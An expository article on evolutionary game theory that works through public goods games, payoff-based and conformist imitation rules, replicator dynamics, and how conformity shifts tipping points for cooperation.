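# How copying the majority changes the evolution of cooperation

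## Public goods games and how strategies spread by imitation

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how behaviours spread through a population when the success of each behaviour depends on what everyone else is doing. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced it in the 1970s to explain contests between animals, where success meant offspring. Social scientists and physicists later applied the same mathematics to culture, where behaviours spread because people copy them. Most of these models assume that people copy whoever earns more. Cooperation does badly under that assumption, because someone who gives something up to help others ends up with less than someone who only takes the help.

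People also copy what most others do, a habit known as conformity. Molleman, Pen and Weissing (2013), in *Effects of Conformism on the Cultural Evolution of Social Behaviour*, called its effect on cooperation "a matter of lively debate". Conformity might keep a cooperative group cooperating, but it might also keep a selfish group selfish or make cooperation collapse sooner where it is already unstable. The outcome depends on the game, the rule by which people copy, and who meets whom.

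### The public goods game

In a public goods game, each of n players may pay an amount c into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor r, and all n players share it equally, whether or not they paid. Players who pay are called cooperators, and those who don't are called defectors or free riders.

Take five players, a cost of 1 and a factor of 3.75. Each unit that goes into the pot becomes 3.75, and each of the five players gets 0.75 of it. So a contributor pays 1, gets 0.75 back, and loses 0.25 on the deal, while the other four gain 0.75 apiece. The payoffs depend on how many of the other four players contribute:

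| Cooperators among the other four | Payoff to a cooperator | Payoff to a defector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 2.75 | 3.00 |

The defector earns 0.25 more than the cooperator in every row, so a player who cares only about money should defect whatever the others do. But five such players earn nothing, while five cooperators earn 2.75 each. Universal defection is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

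In general, a contributor gets back r/n of each unit contributed, so the defector's advantage is c(1 − r/n). Private and common interest conflict only when r is between 1 and n. If r is below 1, even full cooperation loses money. If r is above n, contributors get back more than they put in, and cooperation evolves as a by-product of self-interest (Traulsen and Hauert 2008, *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*).

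### Games between two players

The prisoner's dilemma is the two-player counterpart of the public goods game. Each player cooperates or defects, and the payoffs are R (reward) when both cooperate, P (punishment) when both defect, T (temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, and S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating against a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. A common special case is the donation game, in which a cooperator gives up c to provide the other player with a larger benefit b, so T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c.

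A public goods game with n = 2 and r between 1 and 2 is a prisoner's dilemma. Szabó and Fáth note in *Evolutionary games on graphs* that a round of prisoner's dilemmas in which everyone plays everyone is equivalent to a public goods game. The five-player example gives each player the same payoff as four donation games, each with b = 0.75 and c = 0.0625.

Two other games have the same four payoffs in a different order. In the snowdrift game (T > R > S > P), two drivers are stuck on either side of a drift. Each would most like the other to shovel but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck, so the best reply is to do the opposite of the other player. In a coordination game (R > T and P > S), the best reply is to match the other player. The usual example is the stag hunt, where two hunters together can bring down a stag, but a hunter who waits for the stag alone goes hungry and would have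 done better to catch a hare.

### Two ways of copying success

An update rule is how a player decides whether to change strategy and which one to adopt. In payoff-based imitation, a player compares payoffs with another player and copies that player's strategy with a probability that rises with the other's payoff advantage. Two versions are common.

The simpler version is proportional imitation. A focal player and a model are picked at random. The focal player copies the model's strategy only if the model earned more, with a probability equal to the payoff gap divided by the largest gap the game allows. In the five-player example, the largest gap between a cooperator and a defector is 3.25, so a cooperator who earned 1.25 and is paired with a defector who earned 2.25 switches with probability 1/3.25, or about 0.31.

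The other version is the Fermi rule, which takes its name from a function in statistical physics. A player with payoff π_i copies a model with payoff π_j with probability

1 / (1 + exp(β(π_i − π_j))).

The steepness β sets how much payoffs matter. At β = 0, the player copies the model with probability 0.5, whatever their payoffs. If the model is 1 unit ahead, the probability is 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 5. Players can also copy a worse-off model by mistake. At β = 1, they copy a model who is 1 unit behind with probability 0.27.

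The weakness of both rules is that a model's payoff depends on its group as well as its strategy, but a copier takes over only the strategy. Suppose half the population cooperates and five-player groups form at random. A randomly chosen cooperator then earns more than a randomly chosen defector about 36 per cent of the time, because the cooperator landed in a better group. A defector who copies that cooperator will earn 0.25 less than before in any given group. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) describes the same problem in populations whose members differ, where Fermi imitation can lead players to adopt strategies that benefit the model but not the copier.

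### The replicator equation

Luck of this kind washes out in a large population. To see how, let x be the fraction of cooperators and assume the population is well-mixed, so that anyone may meet or copy anyone with equal probability. When a focal player and a model come together, the focal player is a defector and the model a cooperator with probability (1 − x)x. The reverse pairing has the same probability. Pairs of the same type change nothing. The rate of change of x is therefore

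dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (probability that the defector copies the cooperator − probability that the cooperator copies the defector).

Under proportional imitation the difference in brackets is, on average, proportional to the gap between the mean payoff of cooperators, π_C, and that of defectors, π_D. Lucky and unlucky draws cancel because the rule is linear: doubling the gap doubles the chance of copying. With a suitable unit of time this gives the replicator equation,

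dx/dt = x(1 − x)(π_C − π_D).

Under the replicator equation, a strategy's share grows in proportion to its payoff advantage over the population average. Biologists derive the equation by treating payoff as number of offspring. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, proved that imitation leads to the same equation when players compare the results of a single game, for both two-player and larger games. Earlier proofs had assumed that players compare their average payoffs over many games.

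The Fermi rule isn't linear, so it doesn't give exactly this equation. If players compare average payoffs, the last factor becomes tanh(β(π_C − π_D)/2), which always has the same sign as the payoff gap, so only the speed of change differs. If they compare payoffs from single games, the averaging is more complicated and could change the direction in some games. It doesn't in the public goods game, because cooperators and defectors draw their group-mates from the same pool, and a cooperator always earns 0.25 less than a defector with the same group-mates.

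Now put the public goods payoffs in. A defector in a group of n expects (n − 1)x cooperators among the others, which in the example comes to a payoff of 3x. A cooperator expects 3x − 0.25. The 3x cancels, leaving

dx/dt = −0.25 x(1 − x).

This is negative for every x between 0 and 1, so cooperators decline from any starting point. In the equation's exact solution, the ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks by a constant factor per unit of time. Starting from 90 per cent cooperators, the population reaches 50 per cent after about 8.8 time units and 10 per cent after another 8.8. The average payoff is 2.75x, so it falls from about 2.5 to about 0.3 over the same period, leaving nearly everyone poorer even though they were copying people who were doing better.

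### Rest points, stable and unstable

A rest point is a value of x at which change stops. Under pure imitation, x = 0 and x = 1 are always rest points, because nobody can copy a strategy that nobody plays. A rest point is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance, and unstable if the population moves away. In the public goods game, full defection is stable and full cooperation is not, because a few defectors are enough to make cooperation decline.

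The other two-player games behave differently. For any of them, the replicator equation can have a third rest point at

x* = (P − S) / (R − S − T + P),

where the two strategies earn the same. In the snowdrift game this point is stable and the population settles into a mixture. With T = 4, R = 3, S = 2 and P = 0, two thirds of the players end up cooperating. In a coordination game the point is unstable and divides the range in two. Szabó and Fáth use a stag hunt in which two stag hunters get 5 each, two hare hunters get 4 each, and a mismatched pair gets 0 for the stag hunter and 3 for the hare hunter. Here x* is again two thirds, but now it is a tipping point: above it everyone comes to hunt stag, and below it everyone comes to hunt hare. Theorists call this bistability. The public goods game has none of it under payoff-based imitation alone, and a good deal of the interest in conformity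 comes from the possibility that it might supply some.

All of this assumes a population so large that chance plays no part. In a finite population, cooperators can increase by chance and even take over, which is called fixation. Traulsen and Hauert give a formula for its probability under the Fermi rule when the payoff gap doesn't depend on x. For the five-player game in a well-mixed population of 101 with β = 1, the formula gives 91 cooperators facing 10 defectors about a 6 per cent chance of taking over. If payoffs made no difference, their chance would be 90 per cent.

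### When players meet only their neighbours

The collapse of cooperation depends heavily on the assumption that the population is well mixed, so that cooperators and defectors encounter the same proportion of cooperators. If players interact with and copy only their neighbours, cooperators can form clusters in which they mostly meet one another. Cooperators' survival through such clustering is called network reciprocity.

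On a square lattice, each player plays the donation game with four neighbours, and a straight border separates a block of cooperators from a block of defectors. A cooperator on the border has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3b − 4c, while a defector on the border has one and earns b. The cooperator earns more whenever b > 2c, so payoff-based copying across the border then favours cooperation. In a well-mixed population, the same cooperators would lose for every b and c. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009), a review of spatial and temporal effects, shows zero cooperation in the well-mixed case at every value of the temptation T it includes.

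Network structure can also help other mechanisms support cooperation. *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (2025) reports that costless signals sent before play cannot sustain cooperation in a well-mixed finite population unless β is small, but can help on a network. However, Traulsen and Hauert note that local interaction supports cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but not necessarily in other social dilemmas. The border calculation also assumes a straight border. A lone cooperator among defectors earns −4c and soon disappears, so clusters have to form before they can protect cooperators.

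### Why a learner might look at what is common

To imitate based on payoffs, a learner has to see what other people earn and connect it to what they did, and both are often difficult. *The form of uncertainty affects selection for social learning* points out that the same behaviour may yield a high payoff on one occasion and a low one on another, and that the problem is worst when the average difference between two options is small relative to this variation. In the public goods example, when half the population cooperates, the makeup of the group alone gives a player's payoff a standard deviation of 0.75, three times the 0.25 difference between the strategies. Behaviour is usually easier to see than payoff, and both theory and experiments suggest that people rely more on social information when payoffs are ambiguous.

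The most common choice can also be informative. If nine people each have a 60 per cent chance of picking the better of two options, and they choose independently, the majority is right about 73 per cent of the time. *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals?* states that such results require individuals to do better than chance and to decide independently. People who have already copied one another do not decide independently. Conformity also helps learners when the people they watch face the same task, but harms them when those people face a different one. Bellamy, McKay and colleagues (2022) used this trade-off as the starting point for an experiment in *What is the extent of a frequency-dependent social learning strategy space?*

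This argument is a weak defence of cooperation because defection earns a player more in a public goods game, so a majority that was good at spotting private advantage would be a majority of free riders. The case for following a cooperative majority has to rest on something else, and the usual candidate is social expectation. Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, which serves to form accurate beliefs, from normative conformity, which serves to win a group's acceptance. They make a related distinction between descriptive norms (what people do) and injunctive norms (what people ought to do). *Collective Behaviours*, a 2023 study of both kinds of norm, links descriptive norms to information and injunctive norms to acceptance.

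The models mostly leave out this distinction, because a player who copies the common strategy to be right makes the same move as one who copies it to fit in. For cooperation, it matters that the 0.25 plays no part in that move. A conformist in a group of cooperators keeps cooperating even though defecting would earn more, and a conformist in a group of defectors keeps defecting even though everyone would be better off cooperating.

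## Rules for copying the majority

Conformist imitation means copying the most common strategy with a probability greater than the share of observed players who use it. Suppose 60 per cent of the people in a society eat with chopsticks and the rest use forks. A newcomer who copies one person at random has a 60 per cent chance of taking up chopsticks. In *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change*, Kunst and Mesoudi (2024) count a newcomer as a conformist only if the chance is higher than 60 per cent.

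The review *Conformity in mate choice* credits this definition to Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped found the mathematical study of cultural evolution. The usual definition in psychology is broader and requires only going along with a majority. *Frequency of Behavior Witnessed and Conformity in an Everyday Social Context* calls the narrow kind "hyper-conformity" and uses "conformity" for any case in which a person is more likely to perform a behaviour the more common it is.

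The narrow definition is useful because copying a random person does not, on average, change the fraction of people who cooperate. If a fraction x of players cooperate and each learner copies one of them at random, each learner cooperates with probability x, so the expected fraction in the next round is also x. Chance can still raise or lower the fraction in a small population, but it favours neither direction. In *Modelling cultural evolution*, Jansson (2026) simulated new guests choosing among five restaurants in proportion to the number of people already in each. The most popular restaurant kept changing over the evening. One restaurant came to dominate only when Jansson raised the head counts to a power greater than 1, so that a crowded restaurant attracted more than its proportional share of new guests.

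### Boyd and Richerson's rule

In the simplest version of Boyd and Richerson's rule, a learner observes three randomly chosen players, known as role models. If all three do the same thing, the learner does it too. If they split two to one, the learner leans towards the majority by an amount that depends on a number D. Denton, Liberman and Feldman (2022), in *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity*, set out the probabilities, which for cooperation are as follows:

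| Cooperators among the three | Probability of that sample | Probability that the learner cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | x³ | 1 |
| 2 | 3x²(1 − x) | 2/3 + D/3 |
| 1 | 3x(1 − x)² | 1/3 − D/3 |
| 0 | (1 − x)³ | 0 |

The next fraction of cooperators, x', comes from multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows. The terms without D are x³ + 2x²(1 − x) + x(1 − x)², which equals x times (x + 1 − x)², or just x. That is the random copying part. The terms with D are D x²(1 − x) − D x(1 − x)², and taking out the common factor leaves

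x' = x + D x(1 − x)(2x − 1).

The last term is the whole effect of conformity. It is positive when more than half the population cooperates, negative when less than half does, and zero at x = 0, 1/2 and 1. Full cooperation and full defection are both stable, and the tipping point between them is one half. With D = 0.5 and 60 per cent cooperators at the start, the fraction of cooperators rises to 62.4 per cent after one round and about 97 per cent after ten. A population that starts at 40 per cent falls to about 3 per cent after ten rounds.

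When D is between 0 and 1, it can also be read as the probability that a learner joins the majority of the three instead of copying one of them at random. Such a learner picks a two-to-one majority with probability D + (1 − D)(2/3), which is 2/3 + D/3.

A negative D gives anticonformity, which means copying the common strategy with a probability below its share. The fraction of cooperators then moves towards one half, and a mixture becomes the stable outcome. An anticonformist can still choose the majority strategy more often than the minority one. With D = −0.2, a learner picks a two-to-one majority 60 per cent of the time, but the majority shrinks because 60 per cent is less than its 67 per cent share. The same learner would count as a conformist on the broad definition of conformity, so the two definitions can lead to opposite predictions about which way a population will move.

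Denton and colleagues also consider more role models and more strategies. With four role models and two strategies, the cubic term is unchanged. With five or more role models, a learner may respond differently to a narrow majority than to a large one, so D is replaced by several numbers. If all of them favour the majority, the more common strategy still takes over. If the learner conforms to the majority in some samples and goes against it in others, an uneven mixture of the two strategies can be stable. With three or more strategies, the most common one spreads even without an outright majority, as when the shares are 40, 30 and 30 per cent.

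Many modellers skip the role models and write a formula for the whole population. Kunst and Mesoudi give the probability of adopting a trait with frequency x as

x^f / (x^f + (1 − x)^f),

where f = 1 is random copying and a larger f means stronger conformity. At x = 0.6 the probability is 0.61 for f = 1.1 and 0.69 for f = 2. This isn't quite the same rule. At f = 2 the change in x works out as x(1 − x)(2x − 1) divided by x² + (1 − x)², a divisor that runs from 1 down to 1/2, so the push is up to twice as strong as the cubic term near the middle. The direction is the same everywhere.

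### Other rules that give the same term

In models of cooperation on networks, a player usually looks at one neighbour and decides whether to copy its strategy. In *Conformity Hinders the Evolution of Cooperation on Scale-Free Networks* (Peña, Volken and colleagues, 2009), player i picks a random neighbour j. Among i's k neighbours, n_j play j's strategy and n_i play i's own. Player i copies j with probability (n_j − n_i)/k if that number is positive, and otherwise keeps its own strategy.

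In a large well-mixed population, where each player's neighbours mirror the population, a defector picks a cooperator with probability x and copies with probability 2x − 1 if cooperators are in the majority. Cooperators never copy defectors in that case. Since defectors make up 1 − x of the population, the flow into cooperation is x(1 − x)(2x − 1). If defectors are in the majority, only cooperators switch, and the flow out of cooperation is x(1 − x)(1 − 2x). Both cases give

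dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2x − 1).

*Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues, 2026) uses a softer rule. The player again picks a random neighbour, but copies with a probability equal to the share of that neighbour's strategy in the whole neighbourhood, including the player, so players can copy even a minority strategy. In a large well-mixed population where x is the share of cooperators, a defector who picks a cooperator copies with probability x, and a cooperator who picks a defector copies with probability 1 − x. The difference is x − (1 − x) = 2x − 1, which gives the same equation.

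The match arises because a defector under this rule switches with probability x², the probability that two randomly drawn players both cooperate. In effect, the defector joins the majority in a group of three made up of itself and those two players. This is Boyd and Richerson's rule at its limit of D = 1, with the learner as one of the three.

The two rules involve different amounts of switching. At x = 0.6 under Peña's rule, a defector who picks a cooperator switches 20 per cent of the time, and cooperators never switch. Under Manfredi's rule, a defector who picks a cooperator switches 60 per cent of the time, and a cooperator who picks a defector switches 40 per cent of the time. The net movement is the same, but the extra switching under Manfredi's rule adds noise when the population is small or when each player sees only a few others.

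### The threshold rule

The bluntest way to follow the majority is to switch whenever more than half the neighbours play the other strategy, and to stay put whenever fewer than half do. A threshold rule like this needs an extra instruction for ties. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Conformity enhances network reciprocity in evolutionary social dilemmas*, avoid the problem with a smooth version. If N of a player's k neighbours share the player's strategy, a conformist switches with probability

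1 / (1 + exp((N − k/2)/K)).

This is the Fermi rule with numbers of neighbours in place of payoffs. The noise K is the inverse of steepness, so a smaller K makes the response steeper. Szolnoki and Perc set K = 0.1. The table gives the probability that a player with four neighbours switches under this rule, a noisier version of it, and the two rules from the last section.

| Neighbours who share the player's strategy | Strict threshold | Logistic, K = 0.1 | Logistic, K = 1 | Peña and colleagues | Manfredi and colleagues |
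|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.999999998 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.99995 | 0.73 | 0.375 | 0.45 |
| 2 | needs a tie rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.000000002 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

At K = 0.1 the logistic function is effectively a threshold rule, under which a conformist adopts the majority strategy and chooses at random in a tie. If three of its four neighbours share its strategy, it switches about once in 22,000 updates. At K = 1 it switches in more than a quarter of updates in the same situation, and in 12 per cent even when all four neighbours share its strategy.

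The rules differ most in practice in the row for two neighbours. On a square lattice, a player at a step in the border between cooperators and defectors has two neighbours of each kind. In that position, Szolnoki and Perc's conformist chooses either strategy with equal probability, while Peña's keeps its current one.

In a well-mixed population, though, the threshold rule with four neighbours again gives the cubic term x(1 − x)(2x − 1). The probability of becoming a cooperator is x⁴ + 4x³(1 − x) for a clear majority, plus half of 6x²(1 − x)² for a tie. The sum simplifies to x³ + 3x²(1 − x), the probability that cooperators form a majority among three neighbours, which equals x + x(1 − x)(2x − 1). Conformity is stronger in larger neighbourhoods. At x = 0.6, a learner who joins the majority among three neighbours cooperates with probability 0.65, and one who joins the majority among nine cooperates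 with probability 0.73. The cubic term therefore describes conformity well when samples are small or the response to large samples is mild, but underestimates it when people always follow a large majority.

### Where conformity enters the model

Having chosen a rule, a modeller still has to decide who uses it and when. One option is to let every player use both rules. In the model of Peña and colleagues, each update is conformist with probability α and payoff-based with probability 1 − α, so a player who ignores money today may chase it tomorrow. Molleman and colleagues do the same, under a different letter. Manfredi and colleagues give each player a personal weight, drawn at random at the start and constant from then on, and add the two copying probabilities together in proportion to it. Adding them this way comes to the same thing as tossing a weighted coin between the rules. It also means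 that players sometimes copy a neighbour who earns less than they do. (Their α is the weight on payoff, so a high value means little conformity.)

The second option is to divide the population into two fixed kinds. In Szolnoki and Perc's model, a fraction ρ of players always follow the majority and the rest always compare payoffs. Setting ρ = 0.5 is different from setting α = 0.5, even though half of all updates are conformist in both cases. With α = 0.5 every player eventually compares payoffs, but with ρ = 0.5 half the players never do, and a successful neighbour affects them only as one of the neighbours they count. The fraction of cooperators among conformists can then differ from the fraction among payoff-driven players, so a single x no longer describes the state of the population.

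A third approach keeps payoff-based imitation but changes how readily a player learns. *Wisdom of groups promotes cooperation in evolutionary social dilemmas* (Szolnoki, Wang and Perc, 2012) multiplies the Fermi probability by a factor called learning activity, which is the share of neighbours who play a different strategy, raised to some power q. At q = 0 the factor is always 1, so the Fermi rule is unchanged. At q = 4, a player on a square lattice has a factor of 1 when all four neighbours play a different strategy, 0.32 when three do, 0.06 when two do and 0.004 when only one does, so a player rarely imitates when most of its neighbours share its strategy.

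Under this rule, a player who disagrees with everyone nearby becomes fully open to a comparison of payoffs, but doesn't automatically join them. The rule still favours the majority. When the two strategies earn the same, the Fermi probability is 1/2. In a large well-mixed population with q = 1, defectors then turn into cooperators at the rate x(1 − x) · x/2, and cooperators into defectors at the rate x(1 − x) · (1 − x)/2. The difference is x(1 − x)(2x − 1)/2, which is half the cubic term. The more common strategy gains because its players are harder to convert.

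Other models distinguish types of conformists. Manfredi and colleagues describe one that separates informational conformists from normative ones, and another with "rational" conformists who check how people are doing before they follow the majority. They find no unified framework in the literature, so two papers that report opposite effects of "conformity" may be modeling different things.

### Weight and steepness

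"Sensitivity to the group" can mean two things in these models, and it isn't always clear which one an author has in mind. The conformity weight α is how often a player consults the majority. The steepness β is how sharply the player reacts on those occasions. Molleman and colleagues keep them apart. In their model a learner meets one other player, and if the two play different strategies, a conformist learner switches with a probability that follows a logistic function of the difference in frequency between the strategies. The pull of conformity on x is then

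α x(1 − x) tanh(β(2x − 1)/2).

When β is small, this reduces to the cubic term times αβ/2, so only the product of α and β matters. When β is large, the product no longer determines the pull towards the majority. Molleman and colleagues mostly use β = 2, while Szolnoki and Perc's K = 0.1 with four neighbours corresponds to β = 20 on the same scale. If half of all updates in one population are conformist with β = 2, and a tenth of those in another are conformist with β = 20, the pull at 60 per cent cooperators is nearly the same in both, at 0.099 and 0.096 times x(1 − x). At 90 per cent, it is 0.33 times x(1 − x) in the first and 0.10 times x(1 − x) in the second, because conformists in the second population already react almost as strongly as they can at 60 per cent.

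At the other extreme, when α = 1 and β = 0, every update is conformist but the majority has no influence on it. Each update is a coin toss, and the expected frequencies do not change. A high α alone is therefore a poor measure of how conformist a population is.

### Wanting to agree with others

The rules so far describe how people learn. A person might also match the majority because they enjoy agreeing with others and dislike standing out. Economists would include this preference in the utility function, the quantity a player tries to maximise.

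*Network games with heterogeneous players* (Cao, Sánchez and Zhang, 2026) models the donation game on a network, with a cost of 1 and a benefit b for each neighbour. Besides its material payoff, a player values each neighbour's payoff at a fraction a of its own (altruism) and gains an amount m from each friend who makes the same choice (peer influence). An active player makes a best response, choosing the action with the highest total utility given its neighbours' current choices, so the rule involves no copying.

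If a fraction x of a player's friends cooperate, working through the payoffs shows that cooperating is better when

ab − 1 + m(2x − 1) > 0.

The factor 2x − 1 appears again, but players now weigh it against their other motives. In their simulations, Cao and colleagues set b = 2 and peer influence to a quarter of the strength of each relationship. If every friendship has strength 1, so that m = 1/4, people with a below 0.375 always defect, people with a above 0.625 always cooperate, and only those in between follow their friends. A person with a = 0.45 cooperates when more than 70 per cent of friends do. For someone with ten friends, this is the same as following a simple majority after adding four imaginary friends who always defect. Cao and colleagues prove that any such threshold can be rewritten this way. They also allow for enemies, whom players prefer not to resemble. A player whose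 neighbours are mostly enemies may become a "rebel", who does the opposite of the majority.

A preference for conformity can produce the same dynamics as a conformist learning rule. *The evolution of zero-sum and positive-sum worldviews* gives people extra utility in proportion to the share of their partners who hold the same view. If x is the share of people who hold one of the two views, this extra utility differs between the views by an amount proportional to 2x − 1. When people copy those with higher utility, that difference is multiplied by x(1 − x), which gives the cubic term x(1 − x)(2x − 1). Molleman and colleagues do the reverse, representing conformist learning as a coordination game added to the actual game. They also build the logistic model, because it isn't obvious that a coordination game captures everything about conformist learning.

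Someone with a taste for agreement will still go against the majority if agreeing costs enough. If cooperating cost 3 instead of 1, the person with a = 0.45 would defect even among friends who all cooperated. A conformist update ignores the cost, so tripling it wouldn't change that update. Best response also lets a person do something that none of the neighbours are doing, which a player who can only copy can't do.

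### Conditional cooperation

In public goods experiments, people tend to give more when others give more. This is called conditional cooperation. It resembles conformity but is usually explained by reciprocity, meaning that people return what others have done for them. Bardsley and Sausgruber (2005), in *Conformism and reciprocity in public good provision*, proposed an experimental design to separate the two. In principle, this can be done by showing a person how much strangers in another group gave to a different pot. The person has no reason to reciprocate, because those strangers have done nothing for them, but a conformist could still follow the strangers' example.

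Conformist learning is an update rule, which determines the strategy a player adopts, whereas conditional cooperation is itself a strategy that players can adopt or drop. *Evolution of Conformity in Social Dilemmas* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2015) blurs this distinction by calling conditional strategies "conforming". Each of these strategies consists of an opening move and a degree of response to what the other players did in the previous round. The best-known example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the partner's last move. A population could learn tit-for-tat purely by payoff-based imitation, without conformist learning.

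In experiments, people can often give any amount, not just all or nothing. Denton, Feldman and Johannemann (2026) argue in *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions* that a conformist prefers values that many others have chosen, rather than the group's average, which is the natural benchmark for measuring conformity. If half a group gives everything and half gives nothing, nobody has given the average amount, and a conformist would give either everything or nothing. Their model fitted better than averaging under many of the conditions they analysed, using data from people who estimated a correlation and could revise their answer after seeing others' estimates.

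## Payoff and conformity combined in a well-mixed population

Suppose every player uses both kinds of imitation, with conformity weight α. In a well-mixed population, the change in x is then a weighted sum of the two effects:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(1 − α)(π_C − π_D)/θ + α(2x − 1)].

The new parameter θ is a payoff scale. A payoff difference can't be added directly to a frequency difference, so θ converts between them. A payoff gap of θ has as much influence as a nearly unanimous majority. Peña and colleagues derived this equation for two-player games and note that several earlier models of cultural transmission lead to the same equation or a similar one.

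The factor x(1 − x) is positive whenever both strategies are present, so it affects only the speed of change. The sign of the term in square brackets determines whether cooperation grows or shrinks.

### The tipping point in the public goods game

In the public goods game, a cooperator always earns c(1 − r/n) less than a defector with the same group-mates. Set θ = c and write δ for 1 − r/n, the fraction of each contribution that the contributor doesn't get back. The equation becomes

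dx/dt = x(1 − x)[−(1 − α)δ + α(2x − 1)].

The payoff part of the bracket is now a constant. All of the population's sensitivity to what its members are doing comes from conformity.

Near full defection, x is close to 0 and the bracket is close to −(1 − α)δ − α. This is always negative, so full defection is stable at every value of α. Near full cooperation, the bracket is close to −(1 − α)δ + α. Full cooperation is stable when this is positive, which means

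α > δ/(1 + δ).

Above that critical value, the bracket changes sign once between 0 and 1, at the tipping point

x* = 1/2 + (1 − α)δ/(2α).

In the five-player game with r = 3.75, δ is 0.25 and the critical α is 0.2. If r is only 2, a contributor loses 60 per cent of each contribution, and the critical α rises to 0.375. The tipping points are:

| Conformity weight α | x* with r = 3.75 | x* with r = 2 |
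|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.79 | none, cooperation always dies out |
| 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.575 |

Cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups because each contributor gets back a smaller share of the pot. With r = 3.75 and 50 players, δ is 0.925 and the critical α is 0.48. The critical α is always below one half because δ is below 1 whenever r is positive. So on this payoff scale, a population in which most updates are conformist can always sustain full cooperation once it gets there.

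The term added to 1/2 in the formula for x* is positive whenever cooperating lowers a player's own payoff (r < n) and players give payoffs some weight (α < 1), so the tipping point always lies above one half under these conditions. When cooperators are in the minority, both parts of the bracket are negative, and no choice of α can make their sum positive. Conformity can therefore protect a large enough cooperative majority, but it never lets a cooperating minority grow in this game.

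A tipping point can also arise without conformity. Payoffs can't produce one while the multiplier is fixed, as *Individual wealth-based selection supports cooperation in spatial public goods games* (2016) confirms. But *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) lets the multiplier change with the number of contributors. If it rises evenly from 2.75 for a lone contributor to 4.75 when all five contribute, payoff-based imitation alone produces a tipping point at 56 per cent. So a community where cooperation lasts only above some critical level may be full of conformists, or it may have a public good that works better when more people contribute.

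### When conformity speeds the decline

Below the tipping point cooperation disappears, with or without conformity. What changes is how long it takes. Compared with pure payoff-based imitation, a conformity weight of α changes the bracket by α(δ + 2x − 1). This is negative when

x < (1 − δ)/2,

which is 37.5 per cent for r = 3.75 and 20 per cent for r = 2. Replacing payoff-based updates with conformist ones speeds the decline only below that level. Between it and the tipping point, cooperation still declines, but more slowly than it would have done if everyone had copied payoffs.

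The effect over a whole decline depends on the starting level of cooperation. This table gives the time for cooperation to fall to 10 per cent when r = 3.75. The time units are the same as in the pure payoff case, where each fall from 90 to 50 per cent took 8.8 units.

| Cooperators at the start | All updates payoff-based | Half the updates conformist |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| 50% | 8.8 | 7.1 |
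| 60% | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| 70% | 12.2 | never: cooperation takes over |

A population that starts with 60 per cent cooperators stays just below the tipping point of 62.5 per cent for a long time, because conformity and the payoffs nearly cancel there. Once cooperation has fallen further, conformity works with the payoffs and the rest of the collapse is quick. Conformity therefore slows the decline at first and speeds it up later, so observing only one stage would give a misleading picture of its effect.

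Raising α makes players follow the majority, but it also makes them look at payoffs less often, which by itself slows the decline of cooperation. Copying someone at random slows it in the same way, so Molleman and colleagues use random copying as their benchmark when they study competition between groups. Conformity looks worse against that benchmark here too. Cooperation takes 17.6 time units to fall from 50 to 10 per cent if half the updates are random, but 7.1 if that half is conformist. Compared with random copying, conformity speeds the decline whenever cooperators are in the minority, even between 37.5 and 50 per cent.

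### Conformity as an added coordination game

The conformist term can be treated as a payoff. It equals the difference in payoff between cooperators and defectors in a coordination game that pays 1 for matching a random partner and 0 otherwise. A population that combines payoff-based and conformist copying therefore evolves as if it used only payoff-based copying in a blend of the original game and this coordination game, although nobody receives the extra payoff.

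In the stag hunt with payoffs of 5, 4, 3 and 0, the tipping point without conformity was two thirds stag hunters. With α = 0.5 and θ = 5, the largest payoff gap in the game, it falls to 56 per cent. A population with 60 per cent stag hunters would therefore end up hunting hare if individuals copied only on the basis of payoffs, but would end up hunting stag if half of its updates were conformist. Conformity acts like a second coordination game, so it leaves the two stable outcomes in place and moves the tipping point towards one half.

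Molleman and colleagues use the same device, with a payoff of s for each match. In a prisoner's dilemma, full cooperation is then stable when αs/(1 − α) exceeds T − R, the amount a single defector would gain in a population of cooperators. A problem is that the game itself does not determine s. In their example, T = 1, R = 0.6, P = 0.2, S = 0 and s = 0.2, so the critical α is two thirds. Peña and colleagues' equation, with θ = T − S, gives 0.29 for the same payoffs. The logistic model later in Molleman and colleagues' paper gives 0.21 with their usual settings.

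The critical α of 0.2 in the public goods example depends on a similar choice, θ = c. Under proportional imitation based on single games, θ would be 3.25, the largest possible payoff gap between a defector and a cooperator, and the critical α would be only 0.07. Individuals would then rarely copy on the basis of payoff, because a gap of 0.25 is small compared with 3.25, so a little conformity would be enough to offset the defectors' advantage. The tipping point lies above one half for any θ, but the amount of conformity needed depends on θ.

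### Weight and steepness with logistic rules

Logistic rules replace the single scale θ with two steepnesses, β_P for payoffs and β_C for frequencies. Each force then enters through a hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which levels off at 1 when the difference is large. The combined equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(1 − α) tanh(β_P(π_C − π_D)/2) + α tanh(β_C(2x − 1)/2)],

provided that players compare average payoffs. *Drift reversal in asymmetric coevolutionary conflicts* (2007) describes the payoff part as a nonlinear version of the replicator equation.

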